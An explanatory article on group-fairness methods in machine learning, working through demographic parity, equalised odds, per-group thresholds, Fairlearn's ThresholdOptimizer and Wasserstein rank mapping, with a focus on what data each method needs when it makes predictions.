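# Why some group-fairness methods need a representative population at prediction time

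## Group fairness as a property of a population

Group fairness is a family of statistical requirements on a machine learning model's predictions. Each one requires a particular statistic, such as the share of applicants the model approves, to be equal or nearly equal across the groups defined by a protected attribute such as sex or race. Machine learning models inform decisions about loans, jobs and prison sentences, and a large technical literature covers how to make them meet these requirements. Some of these methods leave the model unable to score a person from that person's data alone. It may also need the person's group label (their value of the protected attribute), a stored record of how scores are distributed in each group, or data on the other people being scored. If that record or those people are unrepresentative, the statistic may not be equal across groups.

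A fairness gap is the difference between groups in a statistic that ought to be equal, such as the approval rate, so it cannot be calculated from a single person's decision. Suppose a bank approves every loan applicant whom its model scores at 50 or more out of 100, and the only applicant so far, from group a, scores 64. The approval rate is one out of one in group a and zero out of zero in group b. The second rate is undefined, so the gap is too. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) enforces fairness over a sequence of decisions that starts with no applicants, so it has to handle this case, and it sets the gap to 0 whenever a group's rate has a zero denominator. This convention is sensible, but the 0 carries no information about the applicant or the model. If the next applicant is from group b and is refused, the gap rises to 1, its largest possible value, whereas if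 he is approved, it stays at 0.

### The definitions, on twenty applicants

Suppose instead that twenty people apply, ten from each group, and that the true outcome for each of them is on record. (A real bank rarely finds out whether the people it turned away would have repaid.)

| Score, group a | Would repay? | Decision | Score, group b | Would repay? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | yes | approve | 81 | yes | approve |
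| 85 | yes | approve | 69 | yes | approve |
| 78 | yes | approve | 62 | yes | approve |
| 71 | no | approve | 53 | yes | approve |
| 64 | yes | approve | 47 | no | refuse |
| 55 | no | approve | 41 | yes | refuse |
| 44 | yes | refuse | 33 | no | refuse |
| 36 | no | refuse | 26 | no | refuse |
| 27 | no | refuse | 18 | no | refuse |
| 15 | no | refuse | 9 | no | refuse |

G is the group label, S is the score, D is the decision (1 for approval) and Y is the true outcome (1 for repayment). P(D = 1 | G = a) is the share of group a that the bank approves.

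Demographic parity requires equal approval rates:

P(D = 1 | G = a) = P(D = 1 | G = b)

The bank approves six of ten in group a and four of ten in group b, so the gap is 0.2. In practice people allow some gap. Gajane and Pechenizkiy (2017), in *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning*, write the requirement as a gap of at most ε, so the bank's decisions pass only if ε is at least 0.2. US employment guidelines use a ratio instead, and require every group's selection rate to be at least four fifths of the highest group's rate. The bank's ratio is 0.4 to 0.6, or two thirds, so it fails. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, describe demographic parity as a stronger version of the four-fifths rule.

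Parity of decisions depends on where the bank draws its line. With a cut-off at 16 points the bank would approve nine people in each group and the gap would vanish; with one at 54 it would grow to 0.3. Oneto and Chiappa (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, make the general point that parity at one threshold need not hold at others, and they present a stricter version, strong demographic parity, which covers the whole distribution of scores:

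P(S ≤ t | G = a) = P(S ≤ t | G = b) for every t

The largest difference between the two sides over all t is a natural measure of failure. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) defines parity as that difference being zero. In the table it is 0.3, for instance at t = 53, where seven people in group b and four in group a score 53 or lower.

The remaining two definitions bring in the true outcome. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equal opportunity, which compares only the people who would repay:

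P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = b)

Each side is a true positive rate. Five people in each group would repay and the bank approves four of them, so both rates are 0.8 and the gap is zero. Equalised odds, from the same paper, adds a matching condition for the people who would default:

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = b)

These are false positive rates, and they differ a good deal: two of five in group a, none of five in group b, a gap of 0.4. (Whether group a should be grateful is another matter. Blandin and Kash (2021), in *Fairness Through Counterfactual Utilities*, point out that a loan does harm to someone who goes on to default on it, although the definitions count every approval as a benefit.)

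So the same twenty decisions satisfy equal opportunity and violate both demographic parity and equalised odds. Researchers disagree about which criterion matters, and the answer depends heavily on how far one trusts the recorded outcomes, Y. Hardt and colleagues object that a bank can satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages match, and that the criterion rules out even a perfect predictor when repayment rates differ between groups. Gajane and Pechenizkiy note that demographic parity doesn't use recorded outcomes, which helps when those records are unreliable. Oneto and Chiappa raise the same concern about equalised odds: if past discrimination has shaped the labels, a model that reproduces them perfectly satisfies the criterion and perpetuates the discrimination.

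All these definitions compare averages, and an average commits the model to very little about any one person. Kearns, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2019), in *Average Individual Fairness*, illustrate this with a society split equally into men and women and, independently, into blue and green people. A classifier that jails every blue man and every green woman, and nobody else, has equal false positive rates between the sexes and between the races. A blue man gets no benefit from that. (Individual fairness, which compares similar people directly, is a response to this weakness.)

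The averages do not depend on the relative size of the groups. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) gives the example of a model that makes a positive prediction for 80% of group a and 40% of group b. If π is group b's share of the population, the overall rate is 0.8 − 0.4π, which falls from 0.8 to 0.4 as π rises from 0 to 1, while the gap between the groups stays at 0.4. A sample with too few people from group b can therefore still give the right gap on average, provided that the people sampled from each group are representative of that group.

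The measured size of a disparity can depend on each group's share of the population. Agarwal and colleagues compare each group's rate with the overall rate instead of with the other group's rate. In the table, both groups are 0.1 away from the overall rate of 0.5, but if group a made up nine tenths of the applicants, the overall rate would be 0.58 and group b would be 0.18 below it. The two measures are zero in exactly the same cases.

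### What a method needs when it predicts

Researchers usually sort group-fairness methods by the stage at which they intervene. Pre-processing changes the training data. In-processing builds the fairness requirement into training, as a constraint or a penalty. Post-processing changes a trained model's outputs.

That sorting leaves open what the finished system needs in order to score the next person. There are five possibilities, and they mostly build on one another:

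1. Only the person's features. Agarwal and colleagues impose demographic parity or equalised odds during training and end up with a rule whose sole input is the feature vector. Such a rule is attribute-blind, unless the designer has put the group label among the features.
2. The group label as well. Hardt and colleagues take an existing score and apply a separate threshold in each group, which makes the rule attribute-aware.
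3. A stored reference distribution as well. Chzhen and colleagues adjust a prediction, such as a salary, according to the person's rank within the group, meaning the share of that group who score at or below the person. To find the rank they keep a reference sample: scores from each group that they gathered beforehand.
4. The rest of the batch, meaning the other people whose predictions the system computes at the same time. Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026), in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, add a final layer to a neural network that replaces a batch of raw predictions with the closest batch that meets the fairness constraint.
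5. A record of earlier decisions. The fairness shield of Cano and colleagues counts how many people from each group have appeared and how many got a yes, and it overrides the model's next recommendation when the final tally would otherwise break the limit.

The items are not perfectly cumulative. A shield, for example, uses the group label, the model's recommendation and the penalty for overriding it, but not the features. The record it needs also depends on the fairness definition. Past decisions are enough for demographic parity, but equal opportunity requires someone to report the true outcome after each decision.

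With only the first three items (features, a group label and a fixed reference sample), an applicant's result does not depend on who else applies. Blandin and Kash list this independence among the assumptions that group fairness inherits from ordinary classification. It does not hold for methods that work on a batch or a running record, so the same applicant with the same file may get a different answer on a different day, depending on who else applied.

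The stage at which a method intervenes doesn't reliably indicate which of the five applies. The layer of Troxell and colleagues is part of the network during training but still needs a batch at prediction. Group thresholds and shields are both post-processing, but a threshold rule is fixed in advance and a shield is not. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) likewise distinguishes shields, which intervene while the decision-maker runs, from other post-processing methods, which modify it once before deployment.

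### Needs in training, and the population behind the guarantee

The methods' data requirements are much more alike in training than at prediction time. Hardt and colleagues state that constructing their rule requires the joint distribution of score, group label and true outcome, or an estimate of it from data, while applying it requires only one person's score and group label. Agarwal and colleagues compared their own method with post-processing and with two ways of altering the training data. They reported that all of them need group labels in training, including those that produce attribute-blind rules, and that only post-processing needs the labels afterwards.

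These methods can be thought of as storing information about the population in different forms. The method of Chzhen and colleagues stores a sorted list of scores for each group. Threshold methods keep only a pair of cutoffs worked out from such a list. In an attribute-blind model, the population has influenced the fitted parameters but can't be read off from them. Checking a finished model requires a population again. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) presents a tool for proving that a classifier is fair. The tool takes a model of the population as a key input because most fairness definitions constrain statistics of subpopulations.

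This is why a guarantee always refers to some population, even when the prediction rule doesn't use one. The rule is a function from inputs to decisions. A group's approval rate depends on that function and on how often each input occurs in the group, which the rule doesn't specify. Careful definitions therefore mention both the rule and the distribution. Agarwal and colleagues define demographic parity "under a distribution" of features, group labels and outcomes, and *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) defines it with respect to a distribution and a list of groups. *Consistent Range Approximation for Fair Predictive Modeling* (2022) describes a classifier as fair on a population, and warns that an estimate from data with selection bias can be wrong for the population of interest.

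Agarwal and colleagues prove a guarantee for the attribute-blind method. With high probability, a group's approval rate differs from the overall rate by at most a bound that, for most families of classifier, shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of training examples from that group. Four times as many examples roughly halve the bound, and the bound for a small group is weak. The theorem applies to approval rates in the distribution that produced the training examples. If the deployed population, meaning the people the model scores in use, follows another distribution, the theorem does not cover it.

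The twenty applicants can show how much difference that makes. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study a change in which the share of people who would repay moves within a group, while repayers go on looking like repayers and defaulters like defaulters. If π now stands for the share of a group that would repay, the group's approval rate is

π × (true positive rate) + (1 − π) × (false positive rate)

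For group a that gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, and for group b 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4, as in the table. Suppose the bank had tested its rule a year earlier, when three quarters of group b would have repaid. Group b's approval rate would have been 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, the same as group a's, and the rule would have satisfied demographic parity exactly. A year later it misses by 0.2. Equal opportunity holds in both years, and the gap in false positive rates stays at 0.4, because this kind of shift does not change any rate that conditions on the true outcome, as Asiaee and Aryan prove in general. The bank has changed nothing between the two years. It applies one cut-off to everyone, keeps no reference sample that could have become outdated, and gives each applicant the answer that an identical applicant would have got the year before.

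## Separate decision thresholds for each group

The bank's single cut-off produced unequal approval rates because the two groups' scores have different distributions. A bank that wants equal rates can give each group its own cut-off.

Demographic parity is the simplest case. Suppose scores in group a follow a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, scores in group b follow one between 0 and 0.8, and the bank can afford to approve 30% of applicants. The top 30% of group a score above 0.70. In group b the corresponding cut-off is 70% of 0.8, or 0.56. For any approval rate r, the two thresholds are

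t(a) = 1 − r and t(b) = 0.8 × (1 − r)

A single cut-off can't achieve this. If the groups are the same size, a cut-off of about 0.62 approves 30% of people overall, but 38% of group a and 22% of group b.

Now a lone applicant from group b turns up with a score of 0.60. The bank looks up 0.56 and approves the loan. It doesn't need any other applicants, or even the scores from which it worked out 0.56, which it could have deleted. It does need the group label, because it would refuse someone from group a with the same 0.60. (The 0.56 is also only right for as long as group b's scores keep the same distribution.)

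Approval rates can still differ on a particular day. If ten random people from each group apply, the bank expects to approve three from each, but the two counts will match only about one day in five.

In practice the bank has to estimate the thresholds from a reference sample. With 100 people from a group, the approval rate in the wider population would typically miss 30% by four or five percentage points, and with 10,000 people by about half a point. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) presents a method that trains the scoring model first and then estimates group thresholds from a sample, given a limit δ on the disparity. If the estimated disparity is already within δ, the method keeps the original classifier. Users can change δ by recomputing the thresholds, without retraining the model.

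### Thresholds that equalise error rates

To equalise error rates, the bank also needs the true outcomes of past cases. The procedure of Hardt and colleagues has four steps:

1. Estimate the joint distribution of score, group label and true outcome.
2. Draw each group's ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold.
3. Find the combinations of the two rates that every group can reach.
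4. Pick the combination with the lowest expected cost, given the costs of a wrong approval and a wrong refusal, and store the thresholds that produce it.

For the twenty applicants in the earlier table, a single cut-off of 50 gave both groups the same true positive rate but different false positive rates. If the bank raises group a's cut-off to 60 and lowers group b's to 45, it approves four of the five repayers and one of the five defaulters in each group, which satisfies equalised odds. It still makes four mistakes in total. The only change in approvals is that one defaulter in group a loses a loan and one in group b gains one.

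This works because both ROC curves happen to pass through the same point. Often two curves meet only at the corners, where the bank approves nobody or everybody, and then the method has to randomise. Suppose the outcomes in the table were different for two people in group b, so that the one with 47 points would repay and the one with 41 would default. The score would then separate repayers from defaulters perfectly in group b, and no single cut-off there would give a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2. The bank could still reach those rates on average by using two cut-offs. It would approve everyone in group b above 60, refuse everyone below 30, and toss a coin for each of the four people in between, two of whom would repay. On average, it would approve four of the five repayers and one of the five defaulters, as in group a.

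Randomising between two thresholds lets a group reach any point on the straight line between the corresponding points of its ROC curve. The reachable points therefore fill the curve's convex hull, and the hulls of different groups overlap even when their curves don't cross. At each false positive rate, the highest true positive rate that all groups can reach is the maximum for the group that the score predicts worst at that rate.

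This is a strange way to treat group b in the example, because the bank has a perfect score for them and deliberately wastes some of its accuracy without making anyone in group a better off. Hardt and colleagues defend the arrangement as an incentive for the lender, which bears the cost of poor prediction in any group and can collect better data. Equal opportunity is less wasteful because only the true positive rates have to match. If the ROC curves are continuous, it can be achieved with one fixed threshold per group, without randomization.

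Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute, to estimate how much of the maximum possible profit a hypothetical lender would keep under each rule. They assumed that the lender breaks even when 82% of borrowers at a given score repay. Their calculation used each group's size, its distribution of scores and its default rate at each score, so they did not need individual records.

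| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for all races | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

The maximum profit comes from setting a separate threshold for each race, at the score where 82% of that group repay. A lender can therefore use group thresholds for profit as well as for fairness. I would not read the percentages as forecasts for a real lender, because "default" here means falling at least 90 days behind on any account, which is far more common than defaulting on a new loan. Hardt and colleagues chose this definition partly because it shows the differences between the criteria more clearly.

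Hardt and colleagues prove that a rule based only on a score and a group label can do as well as any rule that uses all of a person's features and satisfies the same criterion. This holds if the score is the best possible estimate of the chance of repayment, given the features and the group label. For equalised odds and equal opportunity, they also bound the extra expected loss when the score is imperfect. The bound depends on how much the cumulative distributions of the actual and ideal scores differ among repayers and among defaulters in each group. If the largest difference is d and the loss from each decision lies between 0 and 1, the expected loss exceeds the optimum by at most 2√2 × d.

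Using so little data also has a drawback. "Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" proves that two different situations can have the same joint distribution of score, group label and outcome. In one, the best score combines something like a driving record with the group label itself, or with a stand-in for it such as the language spoken at home. In the other, the best score is a person's wealth, which predicts repayment directly and differs between the groups. Many people would call the first profiling and would hesitate to say that of the second, but the procedure must produce the same thresholds in both.

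### What Fairlearn asks for at prediction time

Fairlearn, an open-source Python library for assessing and reducing unfairness, implements the method as ThresholdOptimizer. Fitting it requires features, true outcomes and group labels. Prediction requires only features and group labels, with an optional random seed. ThresholdOptimizer can predict for one person at a time, so it needs neither a batch nor a reference sample at that stage.

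The method stores very little from the population. In an example from Fairlearn's user guide, it stores two thresholds and two probabilities for each group. The example predicts whether diabetes patients will be readmitted to hospital, with equal true positive rates for men and women. For women, the fitted rule uses a threshold of 0.110 with probability 0.628 and a threshold of 0.096 with probability 0.371. A woman who scores above 0.110 always gets a positive prediction, while a woman who scores between the two thresholds gets a positive prediction 37% of the time. For men, the thresholds are 0.104 and 0.099, and the rule uses the lower one only 0.2% of the time.

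If a group's ROC curve is too high for equalised odds, ThresholdOptimizer ignores the scores of a random share of the group and gives those people a prediction by lottery, which is blunter than the coin toss between two thresholds. In the guide's example by race, the share is 44.5% for Asian patients, who have the highest curve, and 7.1% for white patients. The lottery gives a positive prediction with probability 0.511, so an Asian patient with the highest possible risk score gets a positive prediction only 78% of the time, compared with 97% for a white patient. At the lowest possible score, the figures are 23% and 4%.

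The user guide describes the result as "leveling down" and warns that a chance of a positive prediction regardless of the features is unacceptable in some applications. It adds that separate thresholds may count as unlawful discrimination in some contexts. Since version 0.13.0, users have been able to soften the parity requirement by setting a tolerance for the gap, although not for equalised odds.

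### Several criteria at once

*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) reports that post-processing has become a standard tool for meeting constraints on error rates, often as a first step before researchers turn to other objectives. In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) extend post-processing to several criteria at once, including demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity, which requires positive predictions to be correct equally often in every group. Satisfying all of these exactly is generally impossible, so they allow a gap of up to 0.05 in each.

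Their method starts from the same convex hulls and searches for one point in each group's hull, so that the points together meet all the constraints with the smallest loss of accuracy. Predictive parity complicates the search because it is a ratio of rates. The method therefore fixes a target, for example that 70% of positive predictions should be correct, and requires every group to come within 0.025 of it. This makes the constraints linear, so a standard linear program can find the best points. The method repeats this over a grid of targets and keeps the best result. If no set of points satisfies all the constraints, it relaxes every tolerance by the same factor until one does. The final classifier combines group thresholds with random changes to some decisions, and at prediction time it needs only a score, a group label and a random number.

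Jiang and Dobriban tested it on COMPAS, which covers reoffending by US defendants in two groups, and ACSIncome, which uses US census survey data to predict income for five groups. The table gives averages over 50 random seeds. For each criterion, it shows the largest gap between any two groups.

| | COMPAS, before | COMPAS, after | ACSIncome, before | ACSIncome, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
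| Demographic parity gap | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| True positive rate gap | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| False positive rate gap | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Predictive parity gap | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| False omission rate gap (unconstrained) | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

The method met its targets by the paper's standard, which counts a constraint as satisfied if the result is within two standard deviations of the limit. The average predictive parity gap was 0.07 on both datasets, somewhat above the 0.05 allowed. Accuracy fell by seven points on COMPAS and ten on ACSIncome. The resulting accuracies are close to the best available, since an "oracle" that chose its operating points using the test data reached accuracies of 0.62 and 0.69.

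Most of that loss seems to come from adding predictive parity. Jiang and Dobriban also ran an earlier post-processing method by Xian and Zhao that enforced only demographic parity. On ACSIncome, it kept accuracy at 0.78 and cut the demographic parity gap to 0.06, but the predictive parity gap rose from 0.23 to 0.35.

The last row of the table shows a similar side effect in the new method. The false omission rate is the share of people predicted negative who were actually positive. This experiment did not constrain it, and the gap between groups grew several-fold on COMPAS and nearly threefold on ACSIncome. A second experiment on ACSIncome constrained it, along with predictive parity and the true positive rate, at a looser tolerance of 0.10 because 0.05 was often infeasible. Accuracy dropped from 0.78 to 0.57, and the gap in false positive rates, now unconstrained, rose from 0.09 to 0.57.

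Jiang and Dobriban also report that the method intervenes in only about 6% of COMPAS decisions and 3% of ACSIncome decisions. These percentages count changes relative to a rule that already has separate thresholds for each group, so they don't measure how many of the original classifier's decisions stayed the same.

### The objection to randomised thresholds

A randomised rule can satisfy equalised odds exactly and still be hard to justify to someone refused by chance. In *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024) examine the rule that Hardt and colleagues' method produces from the 2003 credit data, where scores range from 0 to 100. The rule refuses white applicants who score below 25, approves those who score 50 or above, and gives those in between a 50% chance of approval.

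The rule treats applicants with similar risk very differently if their scores fall on either side of a threshold, and it gives everyone between two thresholds the same chance of a loan, even when their risks differ greatly. For example, a white applicant with a score of 24.5 has no chance of a loan, while one with a score of 25 has a 50% chance, although the first is only 1.03 times as likely to default. A white applicant with a score of 49.5 also has a 50% chance, although the applicant with a score of 25 is 6.6 times as likely to default.

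Small and colleagues also object to the odds available to each group. Black applicants in the random band have a 97.2% chance of approval, which no white applicant can get, and no Black applicant can get the white group's 50% chance. This violates what they call equalised individual odds, which requires that any chance of approval available to someone in one group be available to someone in every other group.

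Their remedy replaces the flat band with a curve that rises continuously from a probability of 0 at the lower threshold to 1 at the upper one. In the simplest version, the curve consists of two straight lines that meet at height p, a fraction 1 − p of the way across the band, where p is the probability in the flat band. This keeps the average height of the curve equal to p. However, applicants' scores aren't spread evenly across the band, so the average probability across applicants may differ from p. The thresholds and p therefore need to be refitted from the same joint distribution of score, label and outcome.

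For white applicants, the refitted band runs from 9.5 to 52. The formula gives the person with 24.5 points a 19% chance, the person with 25 points nearly the same chance, and the person with 49.5 points an 89% chance. At prediction time, the rule still needs only a score, a group label and a random number.

This may be a smaller departure from the original method than it seems. In both cases, the bank can be thought of as drawing a threshold at random for each applicant. Hardt and colleagues draw it from two values, while a continuous curve is equivalent to drawing it from a range, with the chance of approval equal to the chance that the threshold falls at or below the applicant's score. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) also uses a distribution of thresholds for each group, and argues that randomised classifiers can serve individual fairness. If that is right, the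 problem with the original rule is its sudden jumps rather than its randomness.

Small and colleagues tested the remedy with four shapes of curve on the credit data and on COMPAS. Accuracy within each group stayed within 0.03 percentage points of the original rule's and was sometimes higher. Violations of equalised odds also remained negligible.

The remedy would subject more white and Asian applicants to a lottery. The random band for white applicants was 25 points wide under the original rule and is between 42.5 and 67.5 points wide under the four curves. For Asian applicants, it grows from 13.5 points to at least 24.5. Black applicants mostly gain, since their band shrinks from 61.5 points to 24 or fewer under three of the curves and stays about the same under the fourth. Many people in the wider bands have chances close to zero or one, so the width of a band alone overstates the uncertainty,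 but a bank that adopted the remedy would still have to tell more white and Asian applicants that chance played a part. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), a review, describes an alternative that confines changes to a chosen interval of scores near the decision boundary, where the disparities in errors are concentrated.

The remedy also leaves out the group that the score predicts worst. That group has no surplus accuracy to remove, so it keeps a single hard threshold, which is 30 points for Hispanic applicants in the credit data and 48 for African-American men in COMPAS. By the definition of Small and colleagues, individual odds are still unequal, because everyone in these groups has a probability of either zero or one. A Hispanic applicant is certain to get a loan with 30 points but has no chance with 29.5.

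## Mapping each person's rank within their group to a common score distribution

Group thresholds suit yes-or-no decisions. Many models produce a number, such as a salary, an insurance premium or a predicted grade, and then demographic parity has to hold in its strong form, which requires every group to have the same distribution of scores. Chzhen and colleagues derived the most accurate rule that achieves this when the group label is available at prediction time. The rule assigns scores by people's rank within their own group, so people with the same rank in different groups get the same score.

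Take the two groups from the previous section, with scores that follow a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 in group a and between 0 and 0.8 in group b, and suppose that each group is half the population. The rule needs two functions for each group. The cumulative distribution function, F, converts a score into a rank: F_b(0.40) is the share of group b that scores 0.40 or less, which is 0.5. The quantile function, Q, converts a rank back into a score, so Q_b(0.5) is 0.40 and Q_a(0.5) is 0.50. For these groups

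F_a(t) = t and F_b(t) = t / 0.8

Q_a(u) = u and Q_b(u) = 0.8u

An applicant from group b who scores 0.40 has rank 0.5 in that group. The bank averages the scores at rank 0.5 in both groups, 0.50 in group a and 0.40 in group b, and gives the applicant an adjusted score of 0.45. An applicant from group a who scores 0.50 has the same rank, so they also receive 0.45. In general, anyone with rank u receives 0.9u, so the adjusted scores are spread evenly from 0 to 0.9 in both groups.

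For a person with features x in group s, the formula is

g*(x, s) = Σ p_s′ × Q_s′(F_s(f*(x, s)))

where f* is the original prediction, p_s′ is the share of the population in group s′, and the sum runs over all the groups. Scoring one person therefore takes every group's distribution. The person's own group supplies the rank, and all the groups together supply the score that goes with it. The group shares matter too. If group a made up nine tenths of the population, both applicants would receive 0.49.

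A single cut-off on the adjusted scores replaces the separate thresholds in the previous section. To approve 30% of each group, the bank can approve everyone above 0.63, which corresponds to original scores of 0.70 in group a and 0.56 in group b. It can also move the cut-off later without losing parity. However, an adjusted score is no longer a forecast of repayment. If the original scores were accurate probabilities of repayment, the two applicants with an adjusted score of 0.45 would repay with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.40.

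### Why the rule averages scores at each rank

Chzhen and colleagues measure accuracy by mean squared error. Any rule that satisfies strong parity must give every group the same distribution of scores, so the remaining choices are what that distribution is and who in each group gets which score from it.

For the second choice, keeping people in order always gives the smallest sum of squared score changes. Suppose two people score 0.2 and 0.4 and the new scores are 0.3 and 0.5. If they stay in order, each score moves by 0.1 and the squared changes add up to 0.02. If the lower scorer gets 0.5 and the higher scorer gets 0.3, the sum is 0.10. The Wasserstein-2 distance between two distributions is the smallest root-mean-square change over all such assignments.

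That leaves one number to choose at each rank. In the example, the candidates at rank 0.5 have scores of 0.50 and 0.40, and their weighted average minimises the weighted sum of squared distances to both scores. Averaging at every rank gives the Wasserstein barycentre, the distribution with the smallest weighted sum of squared Wasserstein-2 distances to the groups' distributions. Fernandes Machado, Grondin and colleagues (2025), in *EquiPy*, describe it as a "middle-ground" distribution. Mapping the scores to this distribution adds about 0.0033 to the mean squared error in the example. Raising group b's scores to match group a's would also achieve parity but would add twice as much error.

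Chzhen and colleagues illustrate the rule with salaries. Suppose that 80% of candidates belong to a majority group, and that at some rank the market pays majority candidates 50,000 and minority candidates 40,000. The rule pays everyone at that rank 48,000. They point out that hiring one candidate from each group now costs the employer more, here 6,000 more. The total payroll does not change, because each rank has four majority candidates, who lose 2,000 each, for every minority candidate, who gains 8,000.

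The optimality proof assumes that the original prediction is the best possible one and that scores are continuous. Fukuchi (2025), in *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing*, proves that training a model with parity in mind, rather than adjusting its scores after training, would not improve the rate at which the worst-case error shrinks as data accumulate. The result requires that the adjustment never stretches or compresses scores by more than a fixed factor, that nobody knows in advance how the groups differ, and that learning the original prediction is harder than learning the adjustment.

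### The algorithm

A bank doesn't know the true distributions, so it estimates them from a reference sample. The people in it need features and group labels but no recorded outcomes, which makes them much easier to find than training data. The algorithm of Chzhen and colleagues has five steps:

1. Split each group's sample into two equal halves.
2. Score everyone with the trained model, and add a tiny random amount ("jitter") to each score, for example up to 0.00001 in either direction.
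3. Sort the scores in each half.
4. For a new person, compute the score, add jitter, and find its position in the second half of that person's group.
5. Read off the score at the same relative position in the first half of every group, and average these scores using the group shares as weights.

The first three steps happen once. After that, processing each new person requires only a search through a sorted list, which takes about 13 comparisons for 5,000 scores. Splitting the sample keeps the estimated ranks independent of the scores the algorithm attaches to them, and the proofs use that independence.

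Jitter matters when many people have the same score. If a model gives 30% of group b an identical score, those people together occupy 30% of the group's ranks, but any fixed function of the score gives them all the same adjusted score. Jitter breaks the ties at random, so two applicants with identical files can receive quite different adjusted scores. This is open to the same objection as the randomised thresholds in the previous section.

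The twenty applicants from the first table can serve as a small reference sample if we leave out the split and the jitter. Suppose a new applicant from group b scores 50. Six of the ten people in group b score 50 or less, so the applicant's rank is 0.6. The sixth-lowest scores are 64 in group a and 47 in group b, and the applicant receives their average, 55.5. An applicant from group a who also scores 50 has a rank of 0.4 and receives 38.5. The sample also limits the scores applicants can receive. An applicant from group b who scores 95, higher than everyone in the table, receives 86.5, the same as one who scores 81.

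These steps don't involve the other people who apply that day, so the bank can score a single applicant. The bank does need to keep the sorted scores from the reference sample, although a compressed version can be enough. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2019) used a similar adjustment earlier for classifiers, with 100 quantile bins per group instead of the full list.

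EquiPy, the Python package that Fernandes Machado and colleagues present, implements the method of Chzhen and colleagues. Fitting it requires only a model's scores and the group labels. The package can correct for several protected attributes in sequence, such as sex and then race. It measures overall unfairness by adding up the gaps for each attribute, so a total of zero does not rule out gaps between combinations of attributes, such as between Black women and white men. Treating every combination as its own group would address those gaps but leave fewer people in each reference sample.

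The group label is harder to do without. Guessing it from the other features and then applying the same mapping can move a score in the wrong direction. If the bank mistakes the group b applicant with a score of 0.40 for a member of group a, it computes a rank of 0.40 instead of 0.5 and lowers the score to 0.36 instead of raising it to 0.45. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) reports that guessed labels generally fail to achieve parity. In its test on data about crime in US communities, guessing labels also gave a worse trade-off between accuracy and fairness than a method designed to work without labels.

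### How large the reference sample has to be

Chzhen and colleagues prove a bound on the remaining gap, meaning the largest difference between two groups' cumulative distribution functions after the adjustment. If N is the size of the smaller group's reference sample, counting both halves, the expected gap is at most

6 / √(N + 1)

This guarantees a gap of 0.10 at about 3,600 people and 0.05 at about 14,400. With 100 people the bound is 0.60, and with 35 or fewer it is no help, because a gap can never exceed 1. The bound holds for any trained model, good or bad, and any distribution of scores. It does assume that each group's sample is a random draw from the members of that group whom the model will score. (A later section covers what happens when it isn't.)

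A larger sample from the other group hardly helps. A bank with a million records from group a and 100 from group b still has a bound of 0.60.

If the bank knew each group's true distribution function, ranks would be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 in every group and the gap would be zero. Any gap therefore comes from errors in the estimated functions, and it cannot exceed the sum of the two groups' largest errors. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard result about estimated distributions, the largest error from n people averages at most √(π/(2n)). Only half of each sample goes into the ranks, so n is N/2 and the sum averages at most about 3.5/√N, well below the published bound. By this count, about 1,300 people would be enough for 0.10 and about 5,000 for 0.05, so the figures of 3,600 and 14,400 are sufficient but not necessary.

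"Expected" here means an average over possible reference samples, and a particular sample may do worse. Chzhen and colleagues also prove a much smaller bound, of 2/(N + 2), which falls to zero if the groups' samples are equally large. That bound applies when the gap is measured after averaging over samples, which lets their errors cancel. The first bound is the relevant one for a bank that draws one sample and uses it for years, because that sample's errors remain.

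### Results on real data

Chzhen and colleagues tested the method on five datasets, using 70% of each for training and 30% for testing, and averaged the results over 30 random splits. The table shows their results for a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) with no correction, with an in-processing method that Agarwal, Dudík and Wu published in 2019, and with rank mapping. Errors are mean squared errors, on a different scale for each dataset, and gaps are the largest differences between the groups' distribution functions.

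| Prediction | Uncorrected: error | Gap | In-processing: error | Gap | Rank mapping: error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime in US communities | 0.020 | 0.45 | 0.029 | 0.13 | 0.033 | 0.08 |
| Law students' grades | 0.046 | 0.11 | 0.050 | 0.04 | 0.064 | 0.02 |
| Grades in a US youth survey | 0.055 | 0.55 | 0.065 | 0.07 | 0.070 | 0.03 |
| Portuguese pupils' grades | 3.59 | 0.45 | 3.87 | 0.07 | 4.18 | 0.02 |
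| University students' grades | 1.31 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 0.02 | 1.49 | 0.01 |

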